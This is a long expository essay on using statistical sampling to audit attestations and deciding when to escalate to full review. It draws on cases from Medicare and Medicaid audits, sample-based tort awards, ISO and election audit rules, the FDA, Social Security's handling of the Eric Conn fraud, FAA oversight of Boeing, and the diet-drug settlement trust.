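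Providers can still contest the audit. They can argue that a sampled claim was correct, and if they win, the contractor has to recalculate the estimate. In the clinic's case, overturning a single $500 finding would cut the point estimate by $100,000. They can also challenge the sampling method, but CMS requires them to show an actual error that affects the amount, so a contractor's departure from the manual is not enough on its own. If a sample was found invalid on appeal, the Health Care Financing Administration allowed the contractor to correct the method, collect only what it had found in the sample and begin a new review, or audit the same period again.

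Medicare may not collect an overpayment while an independent contractor reconsiders it, though interest accrues if the provider loses. The U.S. Code also allows a settlement based on less than a valid random sample, in which the provider agrees not to appeal the claims involved.

Nobody seems to know how often appeals succeed overall. The expert writing for ICD10monitor puts the success rate at about 60% when providers dispute the method, but he bases this on cases he has worked on, and providers are more likely to hire an expert when the demand is large and the audit looks weak.

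### New York's full accounting

New York's Medicaid programme presumes that an extrapolation is accurate if a valid sampling method supports it. A provider can rebut the presumption with expert testimony or "an actual accounting of all claims paid", according to the Office of the Medicaid Inspector General's *Sampling and Extrapolation* (2026). A provider that distrusts the sample can therefore replace it with a universal audit at its own expense.

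That expense will often exceed the amount in dispute. In the office's example, auditors disallow $1,486.14 on 100 claims, an average of $14.86 per claim, and extrapolate to $184,207 for all 12,395 claims. Even a full accounting that proved the provider owed nothing would be worth doing only if it cost less than $14.86 per claim. The option is more useful for a provider with a short list of claims, or one whose records a computer can check.

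Providers also have a reason to settle. The office accepts the lower end of a two-sided 90% interval, which gives it 95% certainty that the true amount is higher. For the clinic with 20,000 claims, the lower end would be about $600,000, less than Medicare's $690,000. But if a provider asks for a hearing, the office defends the point estimate, so the clinic would risk another $400,000 by contesting.

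### Every contract, but not every record

The largest current dispute over extrapolation concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who would otherwise use traditional Medicare. The government pays insurers more for enrollees with serious diagnoses, so an insurer gains from recording a diagnosis that the patient's medical records don't support. CMS checks a sample of enrollees' records in risk adjustment data validation audits.

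Early audits produced very different totals with and without extrapolation. According to Mintz's *The RADV Odyssey* (2025), a law firm's history of the dispute, CMS audited 37 contracts for 2007 and identified $13.7 million in overpayments without extrapolating. The health department's inspector general audited selected insurers for the same year, extrapolated, and alleged hundreds of millions of dollars in overpayments.

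CMS adopted a rule in 2023 allowing it to extrapolate for payment years from 2018 onwards. In May 2025 it announced that it would audit every eligible contract for each payment year. The audits for 2019 alone cover about 550 contracts, according to Groom's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results*. Under the plan, CMS audits all eligible contracts but checks only a sample of the records within each one. In a January 2026 memo, described in Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down On RADV Audit Changes*, CMS set the samples at 35 to 200 enrollees per contract, with smaller contracts less likely to get the largest sample.

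Auditing a sample of enrollees from every contract could deter unsupported diagnoses well, because no insurer would escape the audit. But without extrapolation, an insurer repays only the unsupported payments that auditors find in the sample. If a contract has 50,000 enrollees and CMS samples 200, an insurer that collected unsupported payments evenly across its enrollees would return about 0.4% of them. Auditing every contract would then recover little money, and it would deter little unless insurers also faced a penalty for fraud.

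Insurers object mainly to the removal of an allowance called the fee-for-service adjuster. CMS sets its payment rates from traditional Medicare's records, which also contain unsupported diagnoses. Suppose diabetes adds $3,000 a year to a patient's costs, but 10% of the patients recorded as diabetic in traditional Medicare don't have it. The extra cost per recorded diabetic then averages $2,700, and CMS pays insurers that amount. An insurer with 100 recorded diabetics, 90 of them real, receives $270,000, exactly the extra cost of treating the 90. If CMS takes back the payments for the other ten, the insurer keeps $243,000, which is $27,000 less than that cost. With the adjuster, CMS would recover payments only for errors above the rate found in traditional Medicare. CMS accepted the need for the adjuster in 2012 but rejected it in a 2018 proposal and again in the 2023 rule.

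The insurer Humana challenged the rule, and on 25 September 2025 Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal court in northern Texas struck it down. The actuarial firm Milliman notes that he ruled on procedure, not the rule's substance. CMS had justified dropping the adjuster in 2023 with different reasons from those it had published for comment. Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* reports that the judge also found that insurers had relied on the earlier policy and could face enormous unforeseen costs. Since he did not reject the statistics, his decision is not evidence against using a sample to estimate what an insurer owes.

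The government appealed. Georgetown Law's case tracker, *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al*, puts the potential recoveries in the billions. Outside scholars supported the government in the *Brief of Economists and Health Policy Scholars as Amicus Curiae* (2026). Three judges heard the appeal on 5 October 2026 (Fink, Rice and Karagodsky, 2026, *What CMS Audit Rule Means For Medicare Advantage Plans*). Brewer (2026), in *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA*, describes the panel as hesitant to accept that CMS had followed the proper steps.

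While the outcome was pending, CMS proposed a new rule on 16 November 2026 that would again allow extrapolation from payment year 2018 without the adjuster, according to Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS's CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026). The proposal would also let CMS sample subgroups of enrollees, which requires fewer records. By late November the agency had begun audits for every payment year from 2018 to 2024 except 2022, and it expected to issue its first findings, for 2018 and 2019, by the end of the year. The universal part of the plan was going ahead, but the dispute over extrapolation was unresolved.

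### Injury claims decided from samples

Courts have sometimes used samples to decide claims by thousands of injured people against one defendant. In *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos*, Filipinos sued the estate of the dictator Ferdinand Marcos for torture, killings and disappearances that they or their relatives had suffered. A jury found the estate liable, which left about 9,500 claims to value. A computer drew 137 claims at random, and a court-appointed official supervised depositions in the Philippines and judged six of the claims invalid. A jury then set damages, and the court used the results to calculate awards for the remaining torture, killing and disappearance claims. Compensatory damages came to more than $760 million.

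The federal appeals court for the western states upheld this in 1996. It reasoned that the estate's interest was in the total it had to pay, which the sample could estimate well, and that trying every claim would have overwhelmed the court. One judge dissented, arguing that if the class was too big for each claimant to prove causation and damages, the court should not have tried the claims together. The sample made it possible to adjust the total for invalid claims, but not to tell which of the roughly 9,400 unexamined claims were invalid.

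In *Cimino v. Raymark*, Texas judge Robert Parker faced 2,298 asbestos claims, which would have taken more than six years to try even at 30 a month. He sorted the claims by disease into five groups and had juries decide 160 of them, 12 of which resulted in no award. He planned to give each remaining claimant the average award for their group. In 1998 the appeals court rejected the plan because Texas law required proof that asbestos had harmed each claimant, and the Constitution entitled the parties to have a jury decide this and the damages individually. The court objected to using an average at all, so the statistical evidence that the sample was representative made no difference.

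The Supreme Court came closer to the second view in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a discrimination suit on behalf of about 1.5 million women. A lower court had suggested calculating their back pay from a sample, as in *Hilao*. The Court unanimously rejected this "Trial by Formula" because Wal-Mart was entitled to defend each decision, for example by showing that it had denied a woman a promotion for a lawful reason.

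Five years later, in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, the Court refused to ban samples outright. Workers at an Iowa pork plant wanted overtime pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear, but Tyson had not recorded that time. Their expert filmed 744 observations and estimated that the task took about 18 minutes a day in some departments and 21 in another. The Court voted six to two to uphold a verdict of about $2.9 million. It reasoned that each worker could have used the same sample in an individual suit, because the workers did similar work and Tyson had failed to keep the records. Medicare's rule on missing files has a similar rationale, that whoever should have kept the evidence bears the consequences when it is missing.

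The Tyson workers still had to divide the money. Some hadn't worked enough hours to be owed overtime. The jury had also awarded less than half of what the workers' experts calculated, without explaining which estimates it doubted. The Supreme Court left the distribution to the trial court. Chief Justice John Roberts questioned whether that court could find a way to exclude the workers who were owed nothing.

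### Averages compared with verdicts

In *Justice Improved* (1992), Michael Saks and Peter Blanck argued that people who object to averaged awards overestimate the accuracy of individual trials. Two juries that hear the same case may award very different sums, so a verdict is effectively a sample of one from the awards that different juries might make. Averaging the verdicts in many similar cases cancels much of this variation and can bring each claimant's award closer to what he deserves for his injury.

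The average verdict from a sample of trials is a more accurate award than a claimant's own verdict if the claims in a group differ less than juries do. Suppose the claims' true values have a standard deviation of $20,000 and verdicts on the same claim have a standard deviation of $40,000. A claimant's own verdict will typically miss the claim's true value by about $40,000, while the average of 50 verdicts will miss it by about $21,000. But if the true values have a standard deviation of $60,000, the average will typically miss by about $61,000, and the claimant's own trial is more accurate. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the juries share.

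The argument is therefore strongest for narrow groups of similar claims. It does not resolve the complaint of a claimant who can prove that his case is better than average. Suppose 80 of 100 claimants in a group have sound claims worth $50,000 each, and the other 20 have no injury. The defendant owes $4 million in total, an average of $40,000 per claimant. If everyone receives the average, the defendant pays the right total, but each sound claimant loses $10,000 to fund payments to the 20 who are owed nothing. An individual trial might by chance have treated a sound claimant worse, but it would have considered his evidence.

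Paying averages also encourages false claims. In *Hilao*, an invalid claim had about a 1.4% chance of entering the sample. If future claimants expect the same treatment, they can submit a false certificate with little fear that anyone will examine it. Each false claim that succeeds reduces what claimants with valid claims receive, unless the defendant pays more.

### Totals and individual claims

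Suppose the injury fund reads a random 100 of the 2,000 certificates one doctor signed and finds 60 unsupported. It can estimate that he signed about 1,200 unsupported certificates, with a 90% lower bound of about 1,070. If his contract allows the fund to reclaim his fee for each unsupported certificate, the sample is a fair basis for the bill, because he owes the whole amount, he can dispute any of the 60 findings, and the total doesn't depend on which of the other certificates are unsupported.

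The same sample cannot justify refusing the other 1,900 workers, even though each of their certificates has about a 60% chance of being unsupported, which might seem enough for a civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities. The fund would be rejecting about 760 sound claims, and it would have no evidence against any particular worker except his choice of doctor.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described the same difficulty in 1977 with the example of a rodeo. Of 1,000 spectators, only 499 paid to get in, and the organiser issued no tickets to show who had paid. The organiser could sue any spectator and show a 50.1% chance that he hadn't paid. If that were enough, the organiser could win against all 1,000 and collect a second time from the 499 who had paid. Most people find this unjust, although they disagree about why. One common explanation is that the evidence against a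 spectator would be the same if he had paid.

A sample can therefore settle what a clinic owes Medicare, what an insurer owes for a contract, or how much a fund should set aside for bad claims. It can also give the fund a good reason to examine a doctor's other certificates. But to decide that a particular worker's certificate is false, the fund has to examine that worker's evidence.

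## When to move from a sample to full review

Examining every worker's evidence is expensive, so the fund needs to decide how many failures in a sample justify a full review. It should set this threshold and define a failure before anyone opens a file. Otherwise, a doctor under suspicion can reasonably complain that the reviewer chose the threshold to catch him.

### Switching rules

Factories that inspect deliveries in batches have had such rules for decades. The current international version is ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). Inspectors draw a random sample from each batch and accept or reject the whole batch based on the number of defective items they find. They decide how strictly to inspect the next batch based on recent results. Under tightened inspection they typically allow fewer defects, and under reduced inspection they check fewer items.

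Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, traces the standard back to an American military one, MIL-STD-105. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* gives the military version's rules:

| Current inspection | Recent results | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Inspectors reject 2 of 5 consecutive batches | Tightened |
| Normal | Inspectors accept 10 consecutive batches | Reduced |
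| Reduced | Inspectors reject 1 batch | Normal |
| Tightened | Inspectors accept 5 consecutive batches | Normal |
| Tightened | Inspection is still tightened after 5 consecutive batches | Discontinued |

ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) introduced a new procedure for moving from normal to reduced inspection. The 2026 edition lets inspectors skip randomly chosen batches from a producer with a consistently good record.

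Suppose the injury fund treats each month's certificates from a large clinic as a batch. Its reviewer reads 80 and accepts the batch if she finds no more than two unsupported certificates, or no more than one under tightened inspection. If 5% of the clinic's certificates are unsupported, she will reject about 77% of batches under normal inspection and has a 99% chance of rejecting at least two of the first five. If 1% are unsupported, the chance of that many rejections is about 2%. Under tightened inspection, a clinic with 5% unsupported certificates has almost no chance of five acceptances in a row, so the fund would soon stop relying on samples. It should then read every certificate from the clinic, or refuse to accept more until the clinic has fixed the problem.

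ISO intends the rules for a continuing series of batches from one producer, and tells users to apply them to each producer separately. The fund should likewise keep a separate record for each clinic, so that a careless clinic doesn't cause extra checks on a careful one. The rules are less useful for a doctor who signs only a few certificates a year, because he may retire before completing five batches. They also work better for machines that wear out than for people who cheat, because a dishonest clinic that knows the rules can behave for ten months, earn reduced inspection, and then start lying.

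### Election audits that can end in a full count

Some election audits follow a stricter rule. Officials count every ballot by hand unless a sample gives them good enough reason to stop. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) defines a risk-limiting audit as any procedure with a known minimum chance of correcting the reported outcome if it is wrong. "Outcome" means who won, not the exact number of votes. The risk limit is the greatest chance that the audit will leave a wrong outcome uncorrected.

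Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob by 60% to 40%. Officials draw paper ballots at random and keep a score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 1.2 for each ballot for Alice (0.6/0.5) and by 0.8 for each ballot for Bob (0.4/0.5). With a risk limit of 5%, they can stop and confirm Alice's win when the score reaches 20. If she really has 60% of the vote, this takes about 150 ballots on average. If the reported and true results are both 52% to 48%, the multipliers are much closer to 1, and it takes about 3,700. If Alice actually tied or lost, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the officials will very probably count every ballot.

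The sample can confirm the reported winner, but only a full count can overturn the result. According to *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021), officials may also switch to a full count at any time, because this cannot increase the risk of confirming a wrong outcome.

*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* argues that an audit cannot limit risk unless it has a built-in route to a full count. If officials find many errors in a sample and merely report them, a wrongly declared winner still takes office. As a crude solution, the paper proposes counting each race in full with some fixed probability, whatever the sample shows. If that probability is 5%, a wrong outcome has at least a 5% chance of being corrected. But a race with the right outcome is just as likely to get a needless full count,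 whereas a sequential audit uses most of its full counts on the races that need them.

The risk can grow when officials divide the ballots. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018) analyses a procedure that audits two groups of ballots separately. If each audit has a 5% risk limit, the procedure guarantees only that the overall risk is at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. A fund that splits one decision between two regional offices should allow for the same effect.

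The election rule suits attestations when wrongly accepting them would be very harmful. Under this rule, the relying party reads everything unless the sample gives strong evidence that the failure rate is low. That would often be excessive for ordinary injury certificates, for which a test that can stop in either direction is more suitable.

### A sequential test for certificates

Suppose the fund accepts a failure rate of 1% but wants a full review at 5%, slightly above Deming's break-even rate of 4%. Its reviewer reads certificates one at a time in random order. After each one, she updates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable her results would be at a 5% failure rate than at 1%. The ratio starts at 1.

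- A supported certificate has a 95% chance at the higher failure rate and a 99% chance at the lower one, so she multiplies the ratio by 95/99, or about 0.96.
- An unsupported certificate has a 5% chance at the higher rate and a 1% chance at the lower one, so she multiplies the ratio by 5.

She accepts the group if the ratio falls to 0.05, escalates to full review if it reaches 20, and otherwise reads another certificate. If she finds no failures, she can accept the group after 73 certificates. One failure isn't enough to escalate, but she then needs 39 more supported certificates before she can accept, because multiplying by 0.96 about 39 times cancels one multiplication by 5. Two failures among the first seven certificates bring the ratio to just over 20, so she escalates.

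| Failures found | Supported certificates needed to accept | Escalate if the latest failure is among the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | – |
| 1 | 112 | – |
| 2 | 151 | 7 certificates |
| 3 | 190 | 47 certificates |
| 4 | 229 | 87 certificates |

With a fixed sample size, checking the result repeatedly and stopping when it looks right would make the finding unreliable. The sequential test avoids this problem. If the true failure rate is 1%, each certificate leaves the ratio unchanged on average, since 0.99 × 95/99 + 0.01 × 5 = 1. The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who brings $1 to a fair game. He can't have more than a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, or he would make a profit on average. The reviewer therefore has at most a 5% chance of wrongly escalating, however long she reads. The same argument in reverse gives her at most a 5% chance of accepting a group with a 5% failure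 rate. (The actual chances are about 3% and just under 5%.)

The test also saves work. She will read an average of about 115 certificates if the failure rate is 1% and about 80 if it is 5%. A fixed sample would need 181 certificates, with up to four failures allowed, to keep both kinds of error below 5%.

If the true rate lies between the two rates, the test can take much longer. At 2.5% it needs about 170 certificates on average and is almost equally likely to go either way. The fund should set a maximum, such as 300, and decide beforehand what to do if the reviewer reaches it. For dangerous items, it should escalate to full review. A small group may also run out of certificates before the test ends. A doctor with only 50 certificates can't provide 73 supported ones, so the reviewer may have to read them all.

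The test counts every recorded failure as a false certificate. If the reviewer wrongly fails 5% of true certificates, the test will usually trigger a full review even when only 1% of all certificates are false, so a second reviewer should confirm each failure before it is counted.

### Evidence from outside the sample

The fund's payment records can give it good reason to suspect a doctor before it samples any of his files. For example, a doctor who certifies that he gave 60 workers a 20-minute back examination on the same day is claiming to have worked 20 hours that day. If about 2% of workers with lifting injuries have damaged a particular nerve, and one doctor reports this damage in 30 of his 50 patients, he may be inventing it.

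But unusual numbers often have innocent explanations. The doctor with 60 examinations may have assistants, and the one who finds so much nerve damage may be a specialist to whom other doctors send difficult cases. These patterns justify reading more of a doctor's files but don't justify rejecting them.

Several failures by one doctor are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a random sample of 400 certificates from 200 equally busy doctors contains 20 failures, three of them signed by the same doctor. If failures were scattered by chance, a particular doctor would have three or more in only about one in 7,500 such samples. But the reviewer has checked 200 doctors, and the chance that at least one would have three or more is about 3%. This is enough reason to read the rest of that doctor's 50 certificates, at a cost of about $10,000, but not to accuse him of fraud.

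The fund should also be more suspicious of a doctor who is paid only if the claim succeeds, because he has the same reason to lie on every certificate. The fee doesn't prove that he lied on any of them, but it makes a certificate that fails review more likely to be part of a pattern of lying.

The fund should interpret the sequential test in light of outside evidence, because a likelihood ratio of 20 does not by itself mean a 95% chance of a high failure rate. Suppose one doctor in 20 has a failure rate of 5% and the others have a rate of 1%. If a randomly chosen doctor has two failures among his first seven certificates, the likelihood ratio is about 20, but the chance that he has the higher rate is only about 52%. If a credible tip from his former receptionist had already raised that chance to 50%, the same two failures would raise it to about 95%. Strong enough outside evidence can lead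 to a review of everyone, as when the court overseeing the diet-drug settlement ordered an audit of every claim.

### When an attester has fabricated evidence

Proof that a doctor invented a scan is much more serious than proof that he misread one. The fund relies on his signature because it assumes that he looked at the evidence and reported it honestly. The fund already knew that he sometimes makes mistakes, such as misreading a scan, but inventing one shows that he is willing to sign a statement he knows to be false, so his signature is no longer a good reason to believe anything else he has certified.

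A forged scan also casts doubt on the checks the doctor has already passed. Seventy clean files from him may include forgeries that the checks missed. A full review of his work must therefore use evidence he doesn't control, such as the hospital's own scan archive or an interview with the worker.

The discovery is much weaker evidence about other doctors. Suppose 50 doctors have each signed 200 certificates, and each certificate costs $200 to review. Reviewing all of the forger's certificates would cost $40,000, while reviewing all 10,000 would cost $2 million and delay payment to thousands of workers whose doctors have done nothing suspicious. The fund should therefore review the forger's certificates first.

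The fund should extend the review if the fabrication came from a shared source. If the forged scans came from a laboratory that serves twelve doctors, the fund should check all of that laboratory's scans, whoever signed the certificates. If a lawyer supplied doctors with the same false wording, it should check the lawyer's clients. Shared sources are a current problem in medicine. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has warned about independent testing facilities that falsified drug data.

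Choosing too broad a group for full review can be unfair and wasteful. After three deaths in separate gene therapy trials in China, American lawmakers called on the FDA to reject clinical data from the country unless the agency had recently audited the trial site, according to BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*. FDA officials instead proposed more oversight of foreign sites in general and better training for reviewers to identify worrying ones. They noted that many foreign institutions produce excellent data. The deaths are a good reason to investigate those trials, but they are not in themselves evidence that anyone fabricated data, either in those trials or at other Chinese hospitals.

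### The FDA's policy on unreliable applications

The FDA wrote rules for escalation after a scandal over generic drugs. Investigations that began in 1988 found that four FDA employees had taken illegal payments from drug companies. By 1991, investigators had also found that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications. FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), now known as the Application Integrity Policy, explains that every company caught making the payments had also submitted fraudulent applications. When the agency found fraud or discrepancies in one of a company's applications, it usually later found them in others. These companies were already under investigation, so they may be worse than a typical company with one false record, but the pattern supports checking an attester's other work.

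Under its *Application Integrity Policy*, the FDA stops the scientific review of affected applications when a "pattern or practice" of wrongful conduct raises a significant question about the reliability of the data. Review stays on hold until the agency has checked whether the data are reliable. The policy's instructions to staff define a pattern as more than one instance, but a practice can be a single act. The agency doesn't have to prove intent, and repeated careless errors can be enough. This is reasonable because careless errors can mislead the agency as badly as invented data.

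The review can cover one, some or all of a company's applications. If only one is in doubt, the FDA usually handles it through ordinary review, unless the cause, such as untrained staff or missing procedures, affects the whole company. Some companies wanted the agency to examine only applications directly linked to the misconduct. The FDA refused because its investigations had repeatedly found fraud beyond the first application, though it accepted that a narrow check might be enough if one employee was wholly responsible. When false data come from a contractor, the FDA considers whether the applicant knew and whether the same contractor supplied data for other applications.

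The FDA doesn't have to hold a hearing before it starts checking the data. It argues that the check is neither a penalty nor a final decision, and that the usual legal procedures still apply if it wants to refuse an application. One critic replied that an indefinite delay is practically a ban. The objection has some force, since a drug earns nothing while it awaits approval. The policy does allow exceptions for products that patients urgently need.

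The agency seems to use this power rarely. FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* contains 11 firms, five of them marked as out of business, and records no additions since 2011. This may be because serious misconduct has become less common or because the agency prefers other remedies, but the list alone can't show which.

### Social Security and Eric Conn's clients

Social Security, the American agency that pays disability benefits, faced a harder case because the people who stood to lose money had not made the attestations. Eric Conn, a Kentucky lawyer, represented people claiming these benefits. According to Whittemore, in *Hicks v. Commissioner of Social Security*, Conn paid doctors for false reports and paid a judge to decide in his clients' favour. A later court decision published by case.law describes how the agency, after discovering the scheme, made thousands of his clients prove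 their eligibility again.

The agency held new hearings but disregarded all the evidence Conn had submitted from four suspected doctors. This included their test results and what they had observed when examining patients, according to a decision published by Justia. Clients could submit other evidence about their health during the relevant period, but they could not argue that a suspected doctor's report was genuine. Someone who had seen only that doctor might have little else to submit.

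Several clients who lost their benefits sued, and in *Hicks v. Com'r of Social Sec* (2018) the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled for them by two votes to one. It relied on the constitutional right to due process and the law governing federal agencies. The Social Security Administration's *Acquiescence Ruling 19-1 (6)* summarises the decision: before disregarding evidence, the agency must give a factual basis for believing that fraud was involved. The claimant must also have a chance to rebut that basis before a neutral decision-maker, as the agency's instructions confirm (Social Security Administration, 2024). The agency has applied the ruling to residents of the states the court covers since February 2020 (Federal Register, 2020).

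The ruling left Social Security free to re-examine all of Conn's clients but restricted how the agency could use its suspicions once it reopened their cases. The FDA's policy requires less procedure at the start because the agency is pausing an application from the company it suspects, and must still follow the usual steps before refusing it. Social Security, by contrast, was ending payments to people who might have been honest and truly disabled, even if their lawyer and doctor were crooks.

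The injury fund should therefore separate the decision to review from the decision to reject. If there is proof that a doctor fabricated one record, the fund can reopen all of his certificates without a hearing. But before it rejects a worker's claim, it should tell him why it distrusts the evidence and let him respond, for instance by having another doctor examine him. The fund may have to pay for that examination, since a worker with a bad back and no income may be unable to afford it.

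### Returning to sampling

Good results during a full review don't prove that an attester will behave well afterwards, because the review itself may have caused them. The relying party should restore trust gradually and keep checking while it does.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, lets a unit inside Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA withdrew this authority for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two fatal crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems (FAA, 2025). It then issued the certificates for those aircraft itself. Boeing kept some of its delegated authority, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed the wider programme for three years.

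In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume certifying some of these aircraft. Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks, which allowed the regulator to compare the two. FAA (2026) reports that after eight months, findings about production quality were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA had issued the certificates. The agency restored Boeing's authority to certify all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, but continued its inspections and audits.

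Having the FAA and Boeing certify aircraft in alternating weeks is better than waiting for a good record, because the FAA could compare Boeing's work with its own under similar conditions. Assigning each aircraft at random shortly before certification would have been stronger still, since Boeing could foresee who would certify in a given week. The FAA's announcement gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large a difference the comparison could have detected.

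American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s* reports that a side-door panel failed in flight on a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. This happened even though the FAA was issuing every MAX certificate itself at the time. Certification is the last stage of production, when some faults may be hard to see. The FAA expected that sharing the work with Boeing would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. Returning to partial checking can therefore improve safety if the regulator uses the time it saves to inspect stages where faults are easier to find.

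The FDA requires more than a run of good results. Before the agency resumes normal review, a company must complete an internal investigation with an independent outside consultant and carry out a plan to prevent further misconduct, which includes removing those involved from positions of authority over such work. Under FDA procedures, the agency must confirm that the company has done this, and it then lifts the restriction from all affected applications at the same time.

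The fund could combine these approaches for a clinic that had been careless. Once the clinic had fixed its procedures, the fund could read a random half of its new certificates, then a quarter, and return to the normal sampling rate if the failure rate stayed low. It would go back to full review if the sequential test reached 20 again. If a doctor knowingly forged records, better procedures won't make him honest, so the fund can reasonably refuse his certificates for good and help his patients find another doctor.

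### Escalating too late or too readily

Waiting for more evidence is expensive when the attester is committing fraud. Suppose a doctor signs 20 certificates a month, 12 of them are false, and each false one costs the fund $5,000. Each month of delay then costs $60,000, while reviewing 200 of his past certificates would cost $40,000. Delay also harms honest people. By the time Social Security acted against Conn's scheme, thousands of his clients were receiving benefits, and some of those who lost them may have been entitled to them.

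Unnecessary full reviews also do harm. If 1% of an honest doctor's 200 certificates are unsupported, a full review costs $40,000 to prevent $10,000 of losses. A reviewer who wrongly fails 5% of true certificates would also reject valid claims from about ten of his patients unless someone checked her decisions. Other workers would wait longer while she read his files, and the doctor might decide certifying injuries was not worth the trouble.

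The fund can adjust the balance by changing the threshold. If it requires a likelihood ratio of 100 instead of 20, its maximum chance of wrongly escalating falls from 5% to 1%. But the reviewer will have to read about 40 more certificates, on average, before she catches a group with a 5% failure rate. The higher threshold suits cases where a full review is slow and false certificates do little harm. For the certificates that let people operate cranes, the fund should use a lower one.

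Escalating too readily can also discourage attesters from reporting their own mistakes. One commenter on the FDA's policy warned that a company would have no incentive to report fraud it discovered in its own work if it thought the agency was unlikely to find it. The FDA agreed that this was important but left it to be dealt with elsewhere. If an attester voluntarily corrects an honest mistake, the fund could review a larger sample instead of everything. If a clinic reports that one of its doctors has forged scans, the fund still has to review everything he signed, but it can leave the clinic's other doctors out of the full review unless it finds evidence against them.

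## A full audit carried out: the diet-drug settlement trust

A trust that compensated users of two American diet drugs went through most of these steps. In November 2002 it got permission to audit everything two doctors had signed. Twelve days later the court ordered it to audit every claim, which the trust then found it could not do.

### Payment on a signature

About six million Americans took Pondimin or Redux, weight-loss drugs that doctors often prescribed with a third drug as "fen-phen". The manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew both in September 1997 after researchers linked them to leaking heart valves. A federal court in Philadelphia approved a settlement in 2000. The main record of the case comes from the rulings of Harvey Bartle, the judge who later took it over and made the most important decisions.

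According to Bartle (2005), in *Brown v. American Home Products Corp.*, Wyeth agreed to pay up to $2.55 billion to people with serious valve disease. A new body, the AHP Settlement Trust, handled the claims. Payments ranged from $7,389 to $1.485 million, depending mainly on the claimant's age and the severity of the disease. Each claimant needed an echocardiogram, an ultrasound recording of the heart, and a cardiologist had to state on a form, under penalty of perjury, what it showed.

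About 90% of people have some harmless leakage through the mitral valve, on the left side of the heart. Claimants could qualify only if the leak covered at least 20% of the chamber behind the valve. Bartle points out in his November 2002 ruling, *In Re Diet Drugs*, that someone measured at 19.9% would get nothing, while someone just over 20% could receive between $38,422 and $643,500 if they met the other conditions. Whoever made the recording could make the leak look larger by changing the machine's settings or tracing the leak's outline generously.

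The settlement allowed audits of at most 15% of claims each quarter, with up to 5% chosen by the Trust and up to 10% by Wyeth. The Trust had to pay the rest on the attesting doctor's signature alone. In an audit, a cardiologist working for the Trust assessed whether that doctor had a "reasonable medical basis" for his answers, which is a deferential standard.

This was a weak deterrent. Claims for Level II, the most common kind of serious damage, paid about $400,000 on average if they passed an audit. By the deterrence formula, auditing 15% of claims would discourage a false claim of that size only if the penalty were above about $2.3 million, even if the auditors caught every false claim they read. A cardiologist who lied could go to prison for perjury, but a prosecutor would have to prove that he did not believe his own reading.

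### The warning signs of 2002

When the court approved the settlement, experts had forecast that at most 8,345 people would qualify for the larger payments and 27,227 for the smaller ones. They had deliberately chosen assumptions likely to overstate the numbers. By 12 August 2002 the Trust had already received about 42,000 claims and could expect about 75,000 by the deadline.

On its own, this might have meant only that the drugs had hurt more people than the experts thought, but the kind of damage was harder to explain. Among people claiming for a single valve, the experts had expected about 17% to claim for the mitral valve rather than the aortic, but about 73% did. If the drugs had only injured more people, both kinds of claim should have risen together. The experts could have been wrong about the ratio too, but they relied on a strong body of studies, and nobody at the 2000 hearing had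 offered evidence against their forecasts.

The settlement's designers had assumed that claimants would learn of their condition from their own doctors. Instead, lawyers advertised for clients and organised mass screenings, often in hotels. Rice (2003), in *Do these doctors give medicine a black eye?* (*Medical Economics*), reports that the ten biggest law firms spent an estimated $48 million on television advertising over three years. Rice also describes a Californian nurse who had her scan in a hotel suite with no doctor present. A lawyer and another man who was not a doctor told her she had a "very serious" heart problem. A cardiologist she later consulted found nothing significantly wrong.

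### From two cardiologists to every claim

In July 2002 the Trust asked the court to excuse it from paying claims from two closely linked New York law firms. It relied at first on a nurse who said the firms were falsifying information, but dropped his evidence because it doubted his credibility. It then had an expert review 120 of the firms' claims, on which it was about to pay roughly $50 million, and he found seven eligible.

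Bartle held a six-day hearing that September on 78 of the firms' claims, each signed by one of two cardiologists. The Trust's main expert, John Dent, watched the recordings without seeing the two doctors' reports, though he could see the measurements marked on the images. He gave claimants the benefit of the doubt in close cases and still found all 78 readings medically unreasonable. The firms' expert, Scott Roth, found a reasonable basis for all 78. Bartle believed Dent, partly because Roth had watched few of the recordings for the larger group of claims and had relied on a technique that cannot measure how severe a leak is.

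The 78 out of 78 result is not a failure rate, because the Trust began with 88 claims and dropped ten, including five whose readings its expert did not contest.

The cardiologists' working arrangements added to the doubts. Linda Crouse, who signed 53 of the 78, received $1,000 a scan from the firms and usually spent two or three minutes reviewing an easy one. She found moderate or worse mitral leakage in 60% to 70% of the 725 people the firms sent her. In an earlier study, in which she did not know who had taken the drugs, she found it in only about 5% of those who had. She told Rice that better ultrasound equipment and a different method of evaluation accounted for part of the difference. People with symptoms may also have been more likely to answer the lawyers' advertisements, but neither explanation seems enough to account for a more than tenfold difference.

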